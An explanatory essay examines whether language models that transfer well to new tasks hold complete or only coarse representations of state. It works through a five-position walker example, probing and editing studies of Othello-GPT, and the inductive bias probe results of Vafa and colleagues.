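# Do language models that transfer well to new tasks hold only crude or partial representations of state?

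## What the question asks and what would count as a crude state

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. People then use it for tasks it never trained on. They may place a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the network (few-shot use), or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small dataset for the new task. Doing well on such a task is called transfer.

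Good transfer suggests that the network has learned something about how its subject works, beyond which token tends to follow which. This is usually called a world model, though the term is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and defines the term broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The dispute about transfer concerns a narrower sense, in which a world model is an internal representation of a domain's states that the network uses to produce its outputs. In stronger versions, it also represents how those states change. The recent round of the dispute began with *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) and work by some of the same researchers a year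 earlier. Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on game moves or street directions instead of text, because the experimenter knows the true state exactly in those domains.

### A walker on a line

The state of a situation is the set of facts that are enough to determine what can happen next, without the rest of its history. For example, a walker moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. It starts at 1, and at every step it calls out "left", "right" or "stay" and makes that move. It can't go left from 1 or right from 5. A network receives only the calls and has to predict the next one. The set-up comes from Vafa and colleagues. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), the walker is a frog on a row of lily pads.

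The state here is the walker's position. "Right, right, left, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to 3, so the same sequences of moves can follow either one. Since the walker never tries a step that the line blocks, the position always equals one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts.

Predicting the next call takes less than that. Suppose the walker picks evenly among the calls open to it, as in the training data of Vafa and colleagues. The best forecast then gives each open call a probability of one half at either end, where two calls are open, and one third everywhere else, where three are. A perfect predictor therefore gives the same forecast at 2 as at 4. The next-token partition groups states that allow the same next tokens. On this line it has three classes: left end, middle and right end. It is a coarsened state, meaning that it treats several distinct states as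 one.

But three classes are not enough to track the walker, because a "right" from the middle may or may not take it to the right end. A recurrent network, which reads one call at a time and keeps only a running memory, must therefore distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4 to predict perfectly. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can look back over the whole history at every step. In principle, it could recompute each time only whether the rights outnumber the lefts by zero, by four or by something in between. Perfect prediction therefore does not show whether a transformer also represents the exact position.

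### What a few examples leave open

The network now gets a new task. Some of the positions are painted red, and after each sequence of calls the network must predict whether the walker is standing on red. It has a few labelled sequences to learn from.

The 35 legal sequences of four calls can be labelled red or not red in 2^35 ways, or about 34 billion. If there are k possible labels and a learner has seen the labels of m out of n inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit everything it has seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses this count to show how little data alone can determine. Here, ten labelled sequences still leave more than 33 million candidates. Only 32 of the original 34 billion labellings depend on the walker's position alone.

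By the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) traces to Wolpert's 1996 work, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems. A learner can beat chance on some problems only if it has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour certain functions over others.

In the framework of Vafa and colleagues, a world model restricts which functions are possible, so a network that has learned one should lean towards functions that respect the restriction. A network that leans towards functions of position needs one labelled sequence for each of the five positions, and can then label all the others. A network that leans towards functions of the three classes can get only 8 of the 32 colourings right, though it needs fewer examples for those eight. One of the eight colours only the two ends red,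 and if the network is tested on that colouring, it will appear to have learned the line perfectly.

### The argument in premises

The case against reading too much into transfer runs as follows.

1. Researchers measure transfer by outputs: the answers a network gives on a new task.
2. Networks with different internal organisation can give the same outputs.
3. Training rewards only outputs. Two networks with the same outputs get the same score, whatever goes on inside them.
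4. So good transfer does not show that a network represents the full state.

The first premise is close to a definition, and it is easy to build a system that makes the second true. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. For the walker, a table of the 35 four-call histories gives the same answers as a counter that adds and subtracts, until a fifth call is added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, make the same point about trained networks. Two models may behave identically even though one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

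Premise 2 gets weaker as the tests get harder. A network that could learn any of the 32 colourings from a handful of examples would not be working with only three classes, and proposing some hidden organisation would not change that. Anyone who offers transfer as evidence of a world model should therefore be able to say how many of the tasks need the full state, which on the line is 24 of the 32.

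Premise 3 needs a qualification about time. Distinguishing 2 from 4 doesn't help the network predict the next call, but it can help with the one after that, if the walker goes right. In the terms of *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), the distinction is useless for next-token prediction at that moment, like the contents of an Othello square that don't affect which moves are currently legal. So training can favour the full state, though less directly than it favours the three classes.

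The conclusion concerns only the evidence, so the network may still have the full state. It conflicts with the view that better performance brings better internal representations, which Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call representational optimism in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) restate the worry in terms of training, saying that a low loss (the error that training drives down) is not a reliable sign of a good representation.

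A model's failure at a task is also poor evidence that it lacks a representation of state. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that someone who holds a correct map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost repeatedly despite having a map.

### Four things "crude or partial" can mean

People who call a network's picture of the world crude can have quite different defects in mind.

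The network can merge states. For example, it might treat 2, 3 and 4 as one place called "middle" and apply anything it learns about one of them to all three.

A representation of state can also be fractured, which is Kumar and colleagues' term for information about one concept that is split into disconnected pieces, each used in a different context. They compare this to spaghetti code, full of special cases and copied logic. A fractured network might find the walker's position by one rule in short sequences and by an unrelated rule in long ones. Both rules may be right where they apply, but correcting one does not change the other.

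In other cases the network stores every state faithfully and confuses them under strain. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, develop this idea around superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Five positions with five dimensions to themselves need not interfere. Squeezed into a plane as five arrows 72 degrees apart, each overlaps with the arrows on either side by about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. That does no harm while the signal for the true position is strong. On inputs unlike the training data the signal may weaken and the noise grow, until the wrong arrow wins. (For large language models superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues note, if a widely used one.)

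Finally, a model can represent a state without using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context, and inert if it does not. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. The same representation can therefore be deployable in one task and inert in another. For example, a representation of the position might affect the forecast of the next call but not the answer to a question about red paint.

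### What each measurement can show

Researchers have four main ways of telling these defects apart, two of which look inside the network. One of these is the linear probe, which takes the network's activations h, the numbers inside it at some layer, and computes Wh + b to predict a fact such as the position. The researcher fits W and b on labelled runs and tests them on new ones. The probe is kept simple because a complicated one may compute the answer itself from features the network never uses, a risk that the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. To guard against this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. A good score shows only that the information is present, and later steps in the network may not use it.

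An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe found. The experimenter edits the activations, either by erasing the direction the probe found or by copying in values from another run, and checks how the output changes. After three rights the walker is at 4. If the experimenter overwrites that with the code for 5, "right" should drop out of the forecast. Overwriting 2 with 4 should not change the forecast for the next call, so an experimenter who checked only that call would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the position. The effect should appear after one more "right", when the edited position would be 5.

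The other two measurements use only the network's behaviour, not its internals. The first tests whether that behaviour is consistent by comparing histories. Two histories that end in the same position should allow the same continuations, and two that end in different positions should differ in at least one. For example, "right, right" is possible from position 2 but not from position 4. The second measurement tests generalisation from few examples by repeating the red-paint task with many colourings to see what the network bases its generalisations on.

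| Defect | Probe for position | Intervention | Consistency of behaviour | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Cannot separate 2, 3 and 4, if the merging is complete | No separate code for 3 to edit | Next call legal, later calls may not be | A label learned at 2 spreads to 3 and 4 |
| Fractured | A probe fitted on short sequences may fail on long ones | An edit works in one kind of sequence only | Two routes to one position can get different treatment | Lessons from short sequences do not carry over to long ones |
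| Confused under strain | Accurate in ordinary runs, often worse in unusual ones | Strengthening the true position's signal repairs the output | Errors gather in unusual runs | Good on ordinary inputs, poor on unusual ones |
| Inert | Accurate | Edits leave the answer as it was | Can look normal on the training task | Poor where the task needs the position |

Real cases will be harder to classify than the table suggests. A probe that can read the position can usually read the three classes too, which is why Vafa and colleagues object that probes cannot show which of several readable states a network uses. A network could hold all five positions without using them and generalise by the three classes, which would make it both merged and inert. Interventions can also be inconclusive, because if erasing the position changes nothing, the network may not have used it or may have kept a second copy.

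Illegal calls late in a long run are especially ambiguous because merging, fracture and confusion under strain can all produce them. Beckmann and colleagues stress that a map reconstructed from outputs cannot show whether the network's internal map is bad or the network has lost track of its position on a good one.

### When a network counts as using a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg offer criteria strict enough to test. In their account, observation turns the world W into the network's input X, and the network turns X into activations Z at some layer and then into an output Y. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, one from W to M and one from Z to M, that give the same result for every state of the world. For the walker, M is the position, the first function takes it directly from the world, and the second is a linear probe. The experimenter has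 to decide in advance what counts as simple, because otherwise one could apply any function to the activations and call the result a world model.

Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input yields M, and "emergent" only if no simple function of the output does.

If simple means linear, neither position on the line nor the three classes count as learned in this sense. Position fails because adding up the rights and subtracting the lefts is a linear operation on the input, so a probe that finds the position in the activations has found something already nearly explicit in the calls. If the walker could call "right" at 5 and stay put, this sum would no longer give the position, and position could qualify. The three classes fail the other condition because a linear function of the three output probabilities recovers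 the class exactly, so a network that predicts well must contain it. Position passes that condition, since the ideal forecasts at 2, 3 and 4 are identical and nothing computed from them can tell the three apart.

The criteria so far do not require that the network use its representation of state. M. Li and colleagues call a world model causal if its value predicts some varying aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output. Their example is a network that writes product reviews one character at a time and holds the reviewer's mood in a single neuron. The mood determines whether the review is favourable, but not which letter comes next. They add that the relation should also hold for activations that no real input produces, which in practice means edited activations.

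A causally complete representation can still lack detail. The three classes are causally complete for predicting the next call, and so is the position. A network's world model can therefore account for everything the network does on its training task and still be too coarse for 24 of the 32 colourings.

To fit real systems better, the criteria allow a world model to be local, which means it may hold for only some part of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems. The equations also need to hold only approximately, so a network that combines a world model with assorted rules of thumb can still qualify. The criteria cover only states, so a network could meet all of them without representing that a step right from 3 leads to 4.

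## Othello from the inside: a readable board computed by many small rules

The walker's position is little more than a running total of its calls, so finding it inside a network proves little. The state of the board game Othello is harder to track. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs change to that colour. A disc can change colour many times, and a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" gives each disc's position but not its current colour.

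The state is the board together with whose turn it is. As on the line, different states can allow the same next moves.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received only the moves, as 60 tokens for the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, with no description of the board. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for a network trained on about 140,000 championship games. To check for memorisation, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

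They then tried to read each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, found this unconvincing because a nonlinear probe might work out the board itself from a stored record of the moves. The untrained network provides some evidence against this objection. Its activations also carry some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe still got about 26% of squares wrong.

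The edits were stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain by recall of past games.

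### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

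A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when the product mp is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and p but cannot multiply them, so if the network stores m, the probe cannot recover the disc's color. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

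Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector to the activations at each layer to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc worked even better, with an average of 0.02 errors. Mitchell and collaborators tried to refute these results and failed, and Mitchell now accepts that the network uses its board to predict moves.

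The result also does well on the earlier criteria for a "learned" world model. The colours count as learned because flipping makes them a nonlinear function of the moves. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so that part does not count.

An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards, and errors become more common late in the game. From around move 30, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough from then on, because the board is filling up and it is increasingly likely that every empty square is a legal move. They could not tell whether the network leaves its internal board incomplete because it has these simpler rules, or relies on the rules because it computes the board poorly. Editing the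 internal board after move 30 still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board still affects the predicted moves, even if the network can also predict them in other ways.

### Seven language models and the 99% figure

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each one from scratch and also from weights pretrained on text. With the full set of random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%. On smaller datasets, pretraining on text often made the results worse.

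They compared two models' activations for the same games instead of probing for the contents of squares. They fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other and measured how similar the two sets were after mapping. In a second version, they fitted the map without specifying which activations belonged together. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%.

The paper's headline figure, given in its abstract, is that all the models reach "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding". In the introduction, this means identifying the right positions on a board without any training that links moves to a board. The figure therefore concerns where squares lie, not which discs are on them, so it is not comparable to Nanda's 99.6%. It does not appear in any of the paper's results tables.

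Similarity between models is also weak evidence that they represent the full state, because two models that fail to distinguish the same boards could be just as similar. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, BART and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97.2%, although the top move of each was illegal about a third of the time.

### One rule on a small board

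Othello-GPT seems to compute its board quite differently from the way a person follows a game. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied the network's individual neurons, the units that each output a single number. Their best guess was that the network adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that it also has one compact procedure.

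One neuron in the second layer activates when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". On a 4×4 board, those four squares make up the bottom row, so the rule is easy to check by hand. If Black plays A4 while the other three squares are full, White moves next, so "theirs" means black.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | After Black plays A4 | Correct labels for White | Squares the rule gets right |
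|---|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | black, black, black | theirs, theirs, theirs | 3 |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | theirs, theirs, mine | 2 |
| black, white, white | black, white, white | theirs, mine, mine | 1 |

In the last case the move traps nothing in this row, so it must be legal because of another line. If all eight colourings of the three squares were equally common, the rule would be right about two squares in three, which is useful but far from exact. Lin and colleagues found that when this neuron misfires, the network still reaches the correct state of the squares, but in later layers.

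They also found neurons for the next step, working out the legal moves from the board. A move is legal if a straight line runs from an empty square over one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the mover's own. An 8×8 board has 1,036 such patterns, 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. Neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of these patterns almost without error, and 91% by a looser standard.

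*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules. The researchers fitted each neuron with a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network's predictions stayed accurate when well-fitted neurons were replaced with their trees, but accuracy fell sharply when those neurons were removed.

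A more targeted test gave a weaker result. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by 6.2 percentage points when that pattern was present, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern made the move legal. It fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of the first cases, though that was about ten times as often as in the second. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms contribute. Four questions are also too few for the longest lines, because a move that traps six discs in one line depends on eight squares.

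### Does a bag of rules make a crude board?

Mitchell thinks the rules count against a strong world model, and compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' motion fairly well without giving a compact account of it. Such a collection of rules would be hard to adapt to, say, a 10×10 board.

This objection is about how the network computes the board, and a board computed by local rules can still be complete. In the small example, three rules, each as local as the neuron's rule, give the row exactly. B4 ends up black if any of the three discs was black. C4 ends up black if it already was, or if B4 was white and D4 black. D4 never changes.

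For legal moves too, a full set of detectors for the 1,036 patterns on an 8×8 board is equivalent to the general rule. A 10×10 board has 2,256 patterns, so the same detectors would miss more than half of them. That would be a limit on what the network has learned about Othello, but it would not make its representation of an 8×8 position coarser.

It may also be wrong to expect a tidier method from this kind of network. One reader replied to Lin and colleagues' post that a standard circuit for adding numbers also looks like a mass of unrelated local operations when someone inspects its parts one by one. Another pointed out that a transformer cannot use the finished board from one move to compute the next, because it finishes both boards at the same layer. Following the game move by move could take up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Using rules that are probably right and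 making corrections later may be close to the best it can do.

Several papers draw a similar distinction between the state a network represents and how it computes that state. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a world model as a representation sufficient to reconstruct the state, regardless of how the network arrives at it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish tracking the state of the world from finding a compact principle behind the facts. Othello-GPT seems to track the state without finding much of a compact principle. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) likewise accepts that the edits show the board has a role in prediction. Fine-tuning and few-shot tests on Othello address the separate question of whether the board also helps with a new task.

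The state would still be crude if the rules' errors did not cancel out in some positions. The late-game errors suggest that such positions exist.

### Looking for the gaps

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sampled 1,000 games from Othello-GPT's move predictions. Of these, 885 were legal throughout, which implies roughly one illegal move in 500. That rate is higher than the 0.01% Li and colleagues reported, partly because sampling sometimes picks low-probability moves. The 7.1% that Cao and colleagues give for illegal moves late in the game is a cumulative chance per game, not an error rate per move.

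The team also inserted illegal moves into legal games. Some were on occupied squares, some trapped no discs, and some were legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time. This adds to the earlier results because legality depends on how one state may follow another. But the team did not edit the activations, so the signal may not affect the network's later predictions. The probe was least accurate for moves on occupied squares, although occupancy is one of the first things the network computes.

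Training data also make a difference. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Vafa and colleagues that the network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not show this fault.

Ordinary test games may rarely reach the positions where a network fails, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for such positions in chess. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every valid sequence that leaves one available, so a single counterexample refutes soundness. Their program plays White, and each turn it picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

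None of their 24 models was sound. One, trained on 10 million random games, chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but the program got it to make an illegal move in 97% of attempts. Even an opponent playing random legal moves succeeded 67% of the time. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing in about 39% of attempts, but that rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. These results are for chess, so they do not show how Othello-GPT would fare, but they do show that a low average error rate does not guarantee that a model will reliably play legal moves.

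In another attack, the program chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. For models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. In most cases, then, the model made an illegal move even though its activations held enough information to rule it out, so the failures do not show that the models had lost track of the board. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation has no causal role in most of their models.

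That conclusion goes too far, because they probed only the last layer, where a network may no longer be using the board. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, cite earlier work in which edits to late layers of Othello networks failed even though probes read the board accurately. They also cite successful board edits in a chess network.

Brodjian and colleagues' own experiments show that the rules of the game matter as well. They trained the same kind of transformer on standard Othello and three simpler versions, one that relaxes the rules on where players may place discs, one that removes flipping, and one that does both. Probes read the board well in all four, but each simplification made edits less effective, even in a version where the next move still depends on the full board. They connect this pattern to how strongly prediction pushes a network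 to compress its history into a board. That pressure may be unusually strong in standard Othello, where an average move flips 2.2 discs. However, a failed edit could mean only that the probe's directions give no control over the model.

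## Othello and the line of positions: what a model generalises by when it learns a new task

Edits to Othello-GPT's activations show that its internal board affects the moves it predicts, but not whether the board also helps the network learn something else, such as which player has more discs. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test this. It works like the red-paint task repeated with many colourings.

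### The network as a learning algorithm

A pretrained network and a fine-tuning procedure together form a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a function that makes predictions about new inputs. Fine-tuning the network on a dataset D of labelled sequences produces a function m̂_D that labels any sequence. Many functions fit D equally well, and the pretrained weights influence which one fine-tuning produces. The probe measures that influence in four steps.

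1. Toss a coin for every state to give it the label 0 or 1. All sequences that end in a state share its label. On the five-position line, each set of tosses produces one of the 32 colourings.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Use the fine-tuned copy to label a fixed set of held-out sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, then compare their predictions for pairs of held-out sequences.

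The scores depend only on whether the two predictions in a pair match, so a prediction can be wrong and still count in the network's favour. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and let 1(y, y′) equal 1 if two predictions match and 0 if they don't. Averaging over pairs and over datasets gives two quantities:

R-IB = E[ 1(m̂_D(x), m̂_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m̂_D(x), m̂_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

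R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, which means giving the same prediction to two sequences that end in the same state. D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, which means often giving different predictions to sequences that end in different states. Neither is very informative on its own, because a network that answers 0 to everything has a perfect R-IB and a network that guesses at random does very well on D-IB.

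The raw scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing gives an R-IB of one half, and even a perfect learner gets a D-IB of only one half, because two different states receive the same label in half of all coin tosses. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If a is the share of same-state pairs with matching predictions, and b is the corresponding share for different-state pairs, the simplest formulas that do this are 2a − 1 for R-IB and 2(1 − b) for D-IB.

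This small example has two positions on the line, 2 and 4, and two sequences that lead to each. The four rows show fine-tuned copies of a network, one for each possible outcome of the two coin flips.

| Labels of 2 and 4 | "right" (2) | "stay, right" (2) | "right, right, right" (4) | "right, right, stay, right" (4) | Matching same-position pairs | Matching different-position pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
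| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

The network's one mistake is in the second row, where it labels the last sequence as if it ended at 2. Seven of the eight same-position pairs match, so the raw R-IB is 0.875, or 0.75 after rescaling. Ten of the sixteen different-position pairs match, so the raw D-IB is 0.375, or 0.75 after rescaling. Without the mistake, both rescaled scores would be 1. A network that grouped positions by their legal calls would treat all four sequences alike, so its R-IB would be 1 and its D-IB would be 0.

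### Results on the line

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer, two recurrent networks (a plain RNN and an LSTM, which has gates that control its memory), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which also carry a memory from step to step). For comparison, they ran the same procedure on untrained copies, which start fine-tuning from random weights. In each cell below, the first number is for the untrained network and the second is for the one pretrained to predict the next token.

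| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

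On the five-position line, every pretrained network's top prediction was a legal call 100% of the time, and pretraining raised R-IB for all five networks. But the transformer's scores are low for such a simple world. Under the rescaling above, it gave matching labels to 74% of pairs that ended in the same position and to 66% of pairs that ended in different ones. A perfect learner would score 100% and 50%. The LSTM came much closer, with 89% and 54%. That ordering makes sense, because only the networks with a running memory have to distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4 to predict the next call.

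The scores also fall as the line gets longer. Chang, one of the researchers, told MIT that the bias towards the true state was fairly good with two or three positions, and that the models diverged from it as positions were added. On a line of two or three positions, each position has its own set of legal calls, so the next-token partition and the true state are the same. They first differ at four positions, where the middle two allow the same calls. This may explain part of the drop.

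Merging can't be the whole explanation, though. A learner that merges positions 2, 3 and 4 still gives the same answer for two routes to position 3, so it has a perfect R-IB. The transformer's R-IB of 0.483 means it often treated two routes to the same position differently.

### Results on Othello

Othello needs more care because, in randomly sampled games, two sequences almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network that tracked only which squares had been played would therefore appear to track the board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues built their test inputs from 210 openings, all reorderings of the same ten moves. Including every partial opening gives 2,100 inputs.

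The pretrained networks had trained on 20 million games, and their top predicted move was legal at least 99% of the time. Yet pretraining lowered D-IB for all of them. It raised R-IB for four, but the transformer's barely changed, from 0.708 to 0.703, which is well within the margin of error. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks". They also write that all the models do worse on Othello than on the line. That is true of D-IB, but four of the five have a higher R-IB on Othello than on the line with five positions.

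The two scores can be combined as R-IB + D-IB − 1, which is 1 for a perfect learner and 0 for a network that always gives the same answer or one that guesses at random. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scores 0.33. The untrained transformer scores 0.55, the highest of all ten networks, even though it had no pretraining on Othello games.

This result is strange, and it may reflect the test inputs more than Othello. Nothing has trained a transformer with random weights to track the order of moves, so its activations probably depend mostly on which moves have occurred. The full openings all contain the same moves, but the partial ones do not, and two partial openings with the same moves will usually have reached the same board. The shortcut that the researchers tried to exclude may therefore still work for much of the test. If so, the comparison with untrained networks understates what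 pretraining adds, at least for the transformer.

### Do the networks group boards by their legal moves?

If the networks don't generalise by the board, the probe can identify what they use instead only by testing candidates that someone proposes. Vafa and colleagues proposed the next-token partition. They split the pairs of different states into those that allow the same next tokens and those that don't, and calculated D-IB separately for each group. A network that generalised purely by legal moves would get 0 on the first group and 1 on the second.

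| Network | Line, same legal calls | Line, different legal calls | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All ten comparisons go in the predicted direction, and Vafa and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant for every model. (The LSTM's gap on Othello is the least secure. In an earlier version of the paper, with less pretraining, its two scores were 0.447 and 0.448.)

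The Othello transformer gave matching labels to about 77% of pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and to about 69% of pairs with different legal moves. It therefore matched boards only slightly more often when the partition groups them together, and it departed from the partition on many pairs of both kinds. On the line, the LSTM's score of 0.873 for positions 2, 3 and 4 is close to that of a learner that tells them apart completely.

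Another possible explanation for the gap is that the networks treat similar states alike. Positions with the same legal calls are close together on the line. Two different positions from the middle class are 1.3 steps apart on average, against 2.3 steps for two positions from different classes. A network that generalised only by closeness would therefore show a gap too. Comparing positions 2 and 3 with positions 1 and 2 would separate the two explanations, because both pairs are one step apart but only 1 and 2 differ in their legal calls. Othello boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike than average in other ways, though it is harder to say by how much.

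In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the full board after each move, then checked whether the board was right and whether it allowed the right moves. Mamba models in particular often got discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. This can happen, for example, when a row has an empty square on the left, then a white disc, a black disc and a fourth disc, with Black to move. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc, whatever the colour of the fourth.

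The researchers interpret this as the network recovering "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal. That is plausible, since next-token training most directly rewards tracking the discs that decide legality. But many discs on an ordinary board do not affect which moves are currently legal, so even random errors would sometimes be harmless. The result supports the partition only to the extent that the networks' errors were harmless more often than random errors would have been.

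MIT's account goes further, reporting that the models do badly at inferring the overall arrangement of the pieces. That is too strong as a claim about what these networks contain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the earlier probing of Othello-GPT, a similar transformer, on 1,000 random games, and a linear probe still got 98.6% of squares right.

### Transfer improves while the scores do not

The random labels are only a diagnostic, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three tasks that a person might set. In "majority tiles", the network has to predict after every move whether there are more black or white discs on the board. In "board balance", it predicts whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and in "edge balance", whether Black has more discs along the edge, again after every move.

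Pretraining improved accuracy in all fifteen comparisons across the five kinds of network and the three tasks. The transformer's accuracy rose from 0.754 to 0.956 on majority tiles, from 0.855 to 0.965 on board balance, and from 0.967 to 0.996 on edge balance, where even an untrained network does well.

These answers depend on the colours of the discs, which change with every flip, so the pretrained transformer must have carried over something useful about how Othello boards develop. But its R-IB had not changed, and its D-IB had dropped by more than 0.2. From the bias scores alone, one would have expected pretraining to have no effect or do some harm.

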